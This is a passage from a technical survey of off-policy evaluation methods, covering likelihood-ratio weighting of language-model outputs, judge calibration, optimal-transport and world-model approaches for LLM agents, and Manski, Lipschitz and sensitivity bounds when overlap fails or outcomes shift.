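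The results fit this explanation. The typical error was only 0.025, probably because the policies it covers had similar values, but the ranking was no better than chance. Identifying the misleading policy as the worst and guessing the order of the rest would have ranked 70% of pairs correctly.

The stabilised weights could not have given an accurate estimate even for that policy. An effective sample size of 85% means the weights have a standard deviation of 0.43, and ratings between 0 and 1 that average 0.75 have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The weighted average can differ from the plain average by at most the product of these two standard deviations, 0.18, so the estimate could not fall below about 0.57.

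The computed probabilities were also unreliable. The near-copy used the same model and instructions as the logging policy, so all its weights should have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%, not 26%. If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.2 would reduce the effective sample size to 26%. For a 300-token response, that corresponds to an error of about 0.07 per token if the token errors are independent. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the errors to rounding and variation between calls to the hosting service, among other causes. The major closed-model companies offered no way to compute these probabilities for their chat models.

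Even with exact probabilities, weighting can fail on long sequences. Landesberg and Narayan simulated sequences with known weights and found that, for medium and large changes of policy, the error of weighting rose from about 0.02 at 25 tokens to 0.5 at 400, while the error of scoring fresh sequences stayed at 0.01. But the reward in this simulation depended only on the first token, so weighting by that token's ratio alone would have avoided the growth. The simulation therefore shows that full product weights fail on long sequences, but not that every use of the log must fail. With real text, nobody knows in advance which tokens determine the rating.

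Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of poor coverage from those of bad probabilities. They argue that coverage must matter because stabilising would otherwise have improved the ranking more, but this doesn't follow if stabilising removed the differences between policies. Bias best explains the stabilised results. The raw weights probably failed both because they were truly uneven and because the probabilities contained errors. Recording each token's probability as it is sampled, on fixed hardware, would help separate these two causes.

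### If the prompts change too

All five policies answered the same prompts, so the density ratio r(x) was 1 for every prompt. A shift in the prompt distribution would multiply each response's weight by r(x). If the shift were the one in the running example and the response weights were unrelated to prompt type, the second moment of the weights would double. It already exceeded 100 for three of the four policies.

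Scoring fresh responses needs no density ratio, because the new model can answer the new prompts. But the judge's calibration might not hold on those prompts. Suppose the calibrated judge rates responses to easy prompts 0.025 too low and responses to hard ones 0.1 too high. If 80% of the old prompts are easy, the errors cancel and the judge passes the calibration test. If only 40% of the new prompts are easy, its ratings are 0.05 too high on average.

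The labelled sample should therefore come from the new prompts. If labels exist only for the old prompts, one can weight their errors by r(x). This weighting is manageable because the labels are for the new model's own responses and the weights involve no token probabilities.

Landesberg and Narayan measured the effect of a related change in a separate test on pairs of responses. They altered how often the first response won in the calibration data. It won 51% of the time in the test data, and calibrating on data where it won 30% or 70% of the time biased the estimates by −0.14 and +0.14, respectively.

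### Matching responses by meaning

Two responses can say the same thing in different words and have very different token probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid the problem by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They assume a set of old responses with human ratings and a larger set of unrated responses from the new model, on prompts from the same distribution. The method is as follows:

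1. Compute an embedding for every prompt–response pair, and a rating from one or more small language models.
2. Find the weights on the rated pairs that bring them as close as possible to the new model's pairs. *Optimal transport* measures closeness by the least total distance one would have to move the weight of one set to turn it into the other.
3. Average the small models' ratings over the new responses, and add the weighted average of their errors on the rated ones.

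Because the weights are free to vary, the solution that minimizes total distance assigns each new response to the nearest rated one. The weight of a rated response is the share of new responses that are closer to it than to any other rated response. In practice, Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that is faster to compute. Their estimator has the doubly robust form, with these weights in place of likelihood ratios.

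They tested the method by estimating how often people preferred one model's responses to those of its opponents. The table shows the average absolute error of the estimated win rate over ten repetitions.

| Target | Weighting | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
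| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

Optimal transport had the smallest error each time, and it also beat a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, used alone as the judge. But the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied so much between repetitions that optimal transport's advantage there could be due to chance. Token probabilities were unavailable, so the weighting and doubly robust methods used ratios from a classifier, and the comparison doesn't test exact likelihood ratios.

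The choice of embedding also mattered. With word counts instead of a neural embedding, the doubly robust estimator's error for GPT-4 fell from 0.088 to 0.023, compared with 0.013 for optimal transport. The doubly robust estimator did better than optimal transport in one of the four comparisons with word counts.

The method assumes that the small models' errors change smoothly with the embedding, but a single "not" can reverse the quality of an answer while barely moving its embedding. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the embeddings' dimension grows. If they effectively vary in ten dimensions, one term of the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/10), where n is the number of labels, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many labels. Xiang and colleagues compress the embeddings for this reason. Because the embeddings include the prompt, the same weights might also correct for a prompt shift,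 but the experiments kept the prompt distribution fixed.

### Simulating the other side of the conversation

An *agent* is a language model that acts over many turns, for example by searching a shop and clicking on products. Fresh responses are harder to obtain for an agent because each reply from the environment depends on what the agent has just done. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator of the environment on logged sessions. The new agent acts, the simulator generates the next observation in compressed form, and the two alternate until the session ends. Another component predicts the rewards.

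Tests of the simulator covered question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. In each of six set-ups, each method ranked 5 or 10 agents, and its ranking was compared with the agents' real results. The average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.82 for the simulator, 0.48 for normalised weighting (the best alternative) and −0.15 for a doubly robust estimator. The likelihood ratios were extreme, with logarithms as large as 35 in magnitude, or a factor of about 10¹⁵.

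These figures are less precise than they look. Most of the agents were versions of the same model that acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, so the task was mainly to detect how random an agent was. One correlation of 0.67, calculated from only five agents, had a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1. Normalised weighting matched or beat the simulator in three of the six set-ups, although Liu and colleagues attributed this to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

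Another problem, a theoretical one, is that the simulator is steered towards observations after which the new agent's later actions are likely. In a real session, the environment's response depends on the history and the latest action, not on what the agent tends to do next. This steering seems to help with ranking, since removing it cut the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run. But it could distort the estimated rewards, and the study evaluated only rankings.

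### Where weighting remains usable

Weighting can still work if the output is short or the policy changes little. The second moment stays below 4 if the one-token second moment is below about 1.15 for a ten-token answer, or below 1.005 for a 300-token response. Landesberg and Narayan suggest relying on logs alone only if at least 70% of logged responses are typical of the target, and only their near-copy met that standard. Even then, errors in the probabilities can reduce the effective sample size, which was 26% for the near-copy.

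Reweighting can also work if the policy chooses among a few options and the same model as before generates the text that follows. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) evaluated a health coach's choice of tool (search, code, email or none) and style (concise or detailed). The weights used the probabilities of these eight combinations rather than token probabilities. At most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the cap of 50, even though the logging probabilities had to be estimated.

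The conclusions were unreliable despite manageable weights, because the log covered only seven users and 280 rated turns. A policy of always using a tool had an estimated total reward of 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52, compared with 0.04 for never using one. Yet it scored lower on user satisfaction and on tool outcomes combined with engagement, the two components reported separately. The higher total therefore depends on how Ozolcer and Bae weighted the components for different users. They claim only to estimate the value of each turn, since a choice of tool can also affect the rest of the conversation.

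Reweighting only the prompts avoids the token product. Suppose a company has human ratings of its current model's responses and expects more hard prompts next year. Each rating gets weight r(x), as in the deployment-weighted benchmark scores described at the start. In the running example, the second moment of r(x) is 2, whether the responses are ten tokens long or a thousand. The company still has to estimate the density ratio.

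## When overlap is missing or outcomes change

Reweighting requires overlap between the two populations, and the outcome at each input must be the same in both. Without overlap, the log contains no evidence about part of the target population, and if outcomes have changed, the logged outcomes may not match those in the target population. Collecting more of the same data solves neither problem. We can report a range of possible values instead of a single number, or obtain some outcomes from the target population.

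### Inputs with no counterpart in the log

Suppose a tenth of target inputs have no counterpart in the log, and the target policy's value on the other nine tenths is 0.66. The covered inputs contribute 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.594 to the policy's value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the uncovered inputs contribute between 0 and 0.1, so the value lies between 0.594 and 0.694. Statisticians call these limits *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski. Their width is the uncovered share multiplied by the range of possible rewards, so a larger log with the same coverage does not narrow them.

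The usual estimators still give a single number here because each one makes an assumption about the rewards on the uncovered inputs. The plain weighted average treats those rewards as zero and gives 0.594. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.66, which assumes that the uncovered inputs have the same average reward as the covered ones. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator rely on the outcome model to extrapolate to the uncovered inputs. We can't tell from the log which of these estimates is closest to the truth.

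Manski bounds are much less informative when the reward is a rare event. If 4% of covered visitors click and a tenth of all visitors are uncovered, the overall click rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 13.6%. The bounds are also wider for sequences of decisions, because a single uncovered step leaves the rest of the sequence uncovered. If each step has a 1% chance of an action that the logging policy never takes, 63% of 100-step sequences will contain at least one such action.

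### Assuming that outcomes vary smoothly

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the bounds by assuming that similar inputs have similar mean rewards. They consider actions that the logging policy never takes for some inputs. Let f(a, x) be the mean reward of action a at input x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs. The assumption, called *Lipschitz smoothness*, is that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Each covered input xⱼ then limits the reward at an uncovered input x, and the tightest limits are

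$$\max_j\big[f(a,x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\ \le\ f(a,x)\ \le\ \min_j\big[f(a,x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big].$$

In practice, an outcome model estimates f at the covered inputs, where the log contains data to fit it. The same formula applies to inputs missing from the source, since the only information it uses about them is their distances from the recorded inputs.

For example, suppose the uncovered tenth are patients over 70, with an average age of 78, and the treatment's success rate for 70-year-olds in the log is 0.5. If the rate changes by at most 0.01 per year of age, the uncovered patients' average success rate lies between 0.42 and 0.58. The policy value then lies between 0.636 and 0.652, a range about a sixth as wide as before.

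The limits at different uncovered inputs must also be consistent with one another, and ensuring this could have required solving a very large optimisation problem. Khan and colleagues proved that the limits are always consistent. A limit derived through another uncovered input is never tighter than the direct one, because the route through that input is at least as long. Computing the bounds therefore requires only the distances between pairs of inputs.

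They tested the method on 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page during which the site showed randomly chosen news articles. They kept the 10,086 visits consistent with a more selective policy, which showed only the more promising half of the articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that were selective with fewer users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap, and with L = 1 the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than Manski bounds. Setting L = 1 is a weak assumption, since it allows the click rate to rise from 0 to 1 across the range of a single user characteristic. The outcome model's predictions alone overestimated the policies' values.

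The data can show that L is too small, but they can't confirm that it is large enough, because rewards may change more steeply outside the covered region than inside it. In a test on the yeast classification data, the fitted model broke the limit L = 2 in 89% of samples of 10,000 records. Khan and colleagues call the choice of L a subjective judgement and suggest working backwards from the decision to the values of L that would support it. For instance, one of the Yahoo policies was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5% if L was at most 0.5, and someone who knows the site can judge whether that limit is plausible.

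The bounds also have sampling error. With 1,000 records from the yeast data, even the Manski bounds missed the true value by more than 0.01 in a quarter of the samples, although their only assumption about the rewards was true by construction. Standard confidence intervals exist for the Manski bounds, but Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for the smooth bounds as an open problem. The error of the smooth bounds shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of records and d is the number of coordinates. With five coordinates, as in the Yahoo data, halving the error takes about 128 times as many records.

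### Restricting the question

We could instead report the policy's value on only the covered population, which is 0.66 in the example. This needs no assumption about the uncovered tenth, but it doesn't estimate the policy's value on the whole population. It is the right value to report if we can restrict the policy to the covered population, as a hospital could by using the new treatment rule only for patients like those in the log.

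If the policy has to apply to everyone, we can combine the estimate for covered cases with worst-case limits for the rest. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) does this for the effect of a treatment. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate by 0.2 among the 90% of cases that are covered. The effect on the other 10% lies between −1 and 1, so the overall effect lies between 0.08 and 0.28 and must be positive. If the effect on covered cases were 0.1, the overall effect would lie between −0.01 and 0.19, so it could be positive or negative.

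The method classifies cases by whether the probability of treatment is above a threshold, so cases with poor coverage can also count as uncovered. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) does the same for policies that change a continuous treatment, such as a dose, and uses a Lipschitz limit for the part with poor coverage. These bounds are an alternative to capping large weights. Neither approach estimates the hardest part of the target precisely, but the bounds include the error this might cause, which a capped estimate does not show.

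### Hidden differences between populations

Now suppose overlap holds, but action b succeeds on only 40% of hard inputs in the target population instead of 50%. Hard inputs make up 60% of the target population, so the target policy's value falls by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, from 0.66 to 0.60. We cannot detect this drop by reweighting the old data. The weighted estimate is still 0.66, with the same standard error, and the checks on a fitted density ratio still pass because they compare only inputs.

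An unrecorded factor can cause such a change even if the action stays the same. Suppose b succeeds on 60% of hard cases without a certain complication and on 20% of those with it. If a quarter of the hard cases in the log and half of those in the target have the complication, b's success rate on hard cases is 50% in the log and 40% in the target. Recording the complication would make it part of the input, and weighting could then correct for it. Differences between streets within one slice of the road data can cause the same problem.

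The policy can also create a hidden difference. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* points out that two loan applicants with different histories may change their characteristics until their applications look identical. The old repayment rate for such applications may then no longer apply.

### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how large a violation of an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that the bias from a hidden factor is its strength multiplied by its imbalance. In the example, the complication lowers b's success rate by 0.4, and its frequency among hard cases is 0.25 higher in the target, which gives the difference of 0.1. They apply the formula to the difference between two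 treatments, where strength means how much the factor changes that difference. A factor that lowers success equally under both treatments therefore doesn't bias the estimated difference.

If the log records the factor but the target data do not, we only have to guess how much the factor's distribution differs between the two. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator* (2016) treats this case separately from the harder one where neither dataset records the factor. In the example, the value would be 0.72 if no hard cases in the target had the complication and 0.48 if all of them did.

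For a factor that nobody recorded, Asiaee and colleagues express both parts as shares of variation. Let R²_effect be the share of the remaining variation in people's treatment effects that the factor explains, after accounting for the recorded inputs. Let R²_pop be the corresponding share for whether a person belongs to the source or the target. To cause a bias of size B, the factor must satisfy

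$$R^2_{\text{effect}}\times R^2_{\text{pop}}\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}(S)\,\big(1-R^2_{S\sim X}\big)\Big(\frac{B}{\sigma}\Big)^2.$$

S is 1 for people in the source and 0 for people in the target, R²_{S∼X} is the share of the variation in S that the recorded inputs explain, and σ is the standard deviation of the remaining variation in treatment effects. The right-hand side is the *robustness value*. The formula assumes that treatment effects change linearly with the factor and that the factor's imbalance is the same at every input.

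We can apply this to the choice between giving everyone in the target population a or b, where b is better by 0.58 − 0.48 = 0.10. A bias of 0.10 would remove that advantage. With samples of equal size, Var(S) is 0.25, and the easy/hard distinction explains a sixth of it. We can't determine σ from the data because nobody receives both treatments, but it is about 0.59 if a person's outcomes under a and b are independent given the input. The robustness value is then 0.25 × 5/6 × (0.10/0.59)², or about 0.006. A factor that explained 8% of each kind of variation could be enough to reverse the choice.

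To judge whether such a factor is plausible, we can pretend that a recorded characteristic was hidden and calculate the same product for it. In an example from Asiaee and colleagues, the robustness value is 0.04 and the product for age is 0.02, so the hidden factor would have to be "twice as strong" as age. But because bias grows with the square root of the product, that factor would cause only about 1.4 times as much bias as hiding age would. The comparison assumes that the recorded characteristics are a fair guide to the unrecorded ones, which may be false if researchers recorded whatever was easiest to measure.

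A related formula shows why uneven weights increase the danger. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, writes the bias of a weighted treatment effect as

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\,\sigma_\tau^2}.$$

Here w is the weight we used, R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the omitted factor, ρ is the correlation between the errors in the weights and the individual treatment effects, and σ_τ is the standard deviation of those effects. In the running example, the density ratio has variance 1 and σ_τ is about 0.60 under the same independence assumption. With R² = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the bias is 0.10, which again cancels b's advantage. Quadrupling the variance of the weights would double the bias.

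Huang illustrates the method with an American job-training experiment from the late 1980s. Among 636 women in Omaha, access to the programme raised earnings by about $1,100. Weighting those women to resemble participants at 15 other sites raised the estimate to $1,360. Unmeasured differences in motivation could bias this result, but only to the extent that education and previous earnings, which the weights already included, did not capture them.

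### Hidden reasons for the logged actions

Hidden factors can also affect which actions appear in the log. A doctor may give a treatment to patients who look stronger without recording that impression. The recorded probabilities are then wrong for individual patients, even if they are right on average for each input.

The *marginal sensitivity model* limits this problem with one number, Λ, the largest factor by which hidden information is assumed to change the odds of the logged action. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) uses this model and its extensions to calculate the lowest policy value consistent with the data. Suppose doctors, rather than a coin, chose each action half the time in the running example. With Λ = 1.5, the true probability of the logged action in a particular case could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so its policy ratio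 could be anywhere from 1.67 to 2.5. The worst case gives failures the larger ratios and successes the smaller ones, while keeping the average ratio for each kind of input at 2. This lowers b's success rate on hard inputs from 0.5 to 0.417 and a's on easy inputs from 0.9 to 0.875, so the policy value falls from 0.66 to 0.60.

*An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports the criticism that this model is too pessimistic, because a single input with strong hidden influences can determine the limit for all inputs. The paper instead limits the average amount of hidden influence.

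*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) derives worst-case bounds for sequences of decisions in which hidden information affects only one decision. In a test without confounding, its bounds confirmed that an adaptive policy was better for assumed limits on confounding of up to 2.78, compared with 1.32 for a simpler method. Tighter bounds can therefore show that a conclusion is more robust than looser bounds suggest. The bounds still use importance weights, so they are unreliable when there is little overlap.

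### The worst value over a set of distributions

*Distributionally robust evaluation* reports the lowest policy value over a set of possible distributions. This set is often every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ from the estimated one. If the reward is success or failure and the estimated value is 0.66, the lowest value is about 0.59 for δ = 0.01, 0.51 for δ = 0.05 and 0.44 for δ = 0.1. The fall in b's success rate on hard inputs from 50% to 40% corresponds to a divergence of about 0.012.

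Such a set usually allows inputs, actions and rewards to change together. Guo and colleagues object that this can be too conservative when only the inputs and the policy have changed. In the running example, a set centred on the old population needs δ = 0.38 to include the known change from 20% to 60% hard inputs. The target policy's true value is 0.82 on the old population and 0.66 on the target population, but the worst value in that set is 0.43. It is therefore better to correct for the known change in inputs first and use the set only for changes we cannot measure.

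The robust regression method of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, considers a worst case only for the outcome model. The worst-case reward distribution must match, within a tolerance, the log's averages of the squared reward and of the reward multiplied by each feature. The predictions fall back on a default guess where the log has little relevant data.

The method gives a single estimate, not a worst-case value. It protects against poor coverage, but it also assumes that the reward given the input and action has not changed, so it would not detect the fall from 50% to 40%. Its proven error bound depends on the share of the target that the log covers and on the default's error elsewhere. If a tenth of the target is uncovered, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the default is 0.5, that tenth alone brings the bound on the bias to 0.16. The general bound is loose here, because the default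 can be off by at most 0.5, which limits the bias from that tenth to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

In the tests described earlier, adjusting the outcome model for both the covariate shift and the policy change worked best when the weights were known, but not when they were estimated. When the inputs followed a shifted bell curve, adjusting for both changes rather than the policy change alone helped more as the shift grew.

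The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the size of the set. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose Λ from their prior beliefs. A cautious analyst and an optimistic one can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same log. Robust regression requires a similar judgement about its default prediction.

Reporting how large δ must be to change the decision lets people who know the population argue about whether outcomes are likely to change that much. Suppose the target population's own records show that the current policy earns 0.53 there. The new policy's worst-case value stays above 0.53 until δ reaches about 0.036, which is three times the divergence produced by the fall in b's success rate.

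### Learning from several populations

A hospital may have a few records of its own and many from other hospitals where treatments work somewhat better or worse. Natsubori and colleagues developed an estimator called COPE for this situation. It assumes that the mean reward in each *domain*, such as a hospital or country, is the sum of a part that similar domains share and a part specific to that domain. Let C be a group of domains similar to the target, including the target itself, with n_C records in total. The estimator is

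$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i\in T}\hat v_T(x_i)+\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{k\in C}\sum_{i\in k} w_C(a_i,x_i)\big(y_i-\hat f_k(a_i,x_i)\big).$$

The first term averages the predicted rewards over the target's n_T inputs. The second corrects the predictions using errors from the whole group. The weight w_C is how often the input and action would occur in the target under the new policy, divided by how often they occur in the group's combined log. An action that the target has never used can therefore still receive a finite weight if another domain in the group has used it. (The printed formula uses the target's prediction for every record, but the stated bias requires a prediction for each record's own domain.)

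The estimator is unbiased if the outcome model gets the *differences* between domains right, even if its predictions are all too high or too low by the same amount. Suppose that b succeeds on 40% of hard inputs in the target and 50% in another hospital, and that the model predicts 45% and 55%. Comparing the model's prediction with the outcomes at the other hospital reveals that it is 5 points too high, and subtracting 5 points from the target's prediction gives the correct 40%. But if the model predicts 50% for both, there is no error at the other hospital to correct for, and the target's prediction stays 10 points too high. The model needs outcomes from the target to learn the difference, so for an action with no outcomes there, the difference has to be assumed.

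Natsubori and colleagues tested COPE on data from 1,411 users of a video app who had all watched the same 30 videos. They simulated ten domains, usually with 100 records each, and grouped the target domain with the three whose average logged rewards were closest to its own. With only one target record per video, the best alternative, the direct method, had 6.79 times COPE's mean squared error, or about 2.6 times its root mean squared error. COPE also did best as the share of videos never shown in the target's log rose from 0 to 80%. Its bias remained small even when the logging policy always showed about 70% of users a single video each.

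However, the simulated domains in these tests differed in their users and logging policies, while a given user's mean reward for a given video was the same in every domain. The tests therefore show that COPE can combine logs with different coverage, but not that it can learn differences in rewards from a few target records.

Grouping domains by their average logged reward is also questionable. In the running example, the logging policy's average reward is 0.71 on the old mix of inputs and 0.53 on the new one, although the reward for each input and action is the same. This rule could therefore separate those two populations, and it could group populations that have similar averages but different rewards for the same inputs and actions.

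### What a few labelled target cases add

Outcomes from the target population can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose we run the target policy on a few target cases and record the rewards. The table compares the ranges estimated from these cases, which are approximate 95% intervals, with the bounds from the start of this section, where a tenth of the inputs were uncovered. The bounds do not account for sampling error in the log.

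| Approach | Labelled target cases | Width of range | Assumes unchanged outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski bounds | 0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Smoothness, at most 0.01 per year of age | 0 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Labels from the uncovered tenth only | 25 | 0.04 at most | Only on covered inputs |
| Labels from a random sample | 100 | 0.19 | No |
| Labels from a random sample | 350 | 0.10 | No |

If missing overlap is the only problem, 25 well-chosen cases are more useful than 350 random ones, because uncertainty about a tenth of the population affects the total only a tenth as much. The smoothness assumption gives a narrower range without any labels, but that range is wrong if the success rate falls faster after 70 than we assumed. Even a few labels from patients in their eighties could reveal a steep fall.

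Changed outcomes are harder to find, because the change could be anywhere. If we suspect that outcomes changed on the hard inputs, 100 labelled hard cases give a standard error of about 0.05 for b's success rate. A fall from 50% to 40% would be statistically significant only about half the time, while 400 cases would detect it more than nine times in ten. As with the audit of language-model judges, finding no change doesn't rule out a moderate one, and sensitivity analysis can show whether a change of that size would matter.
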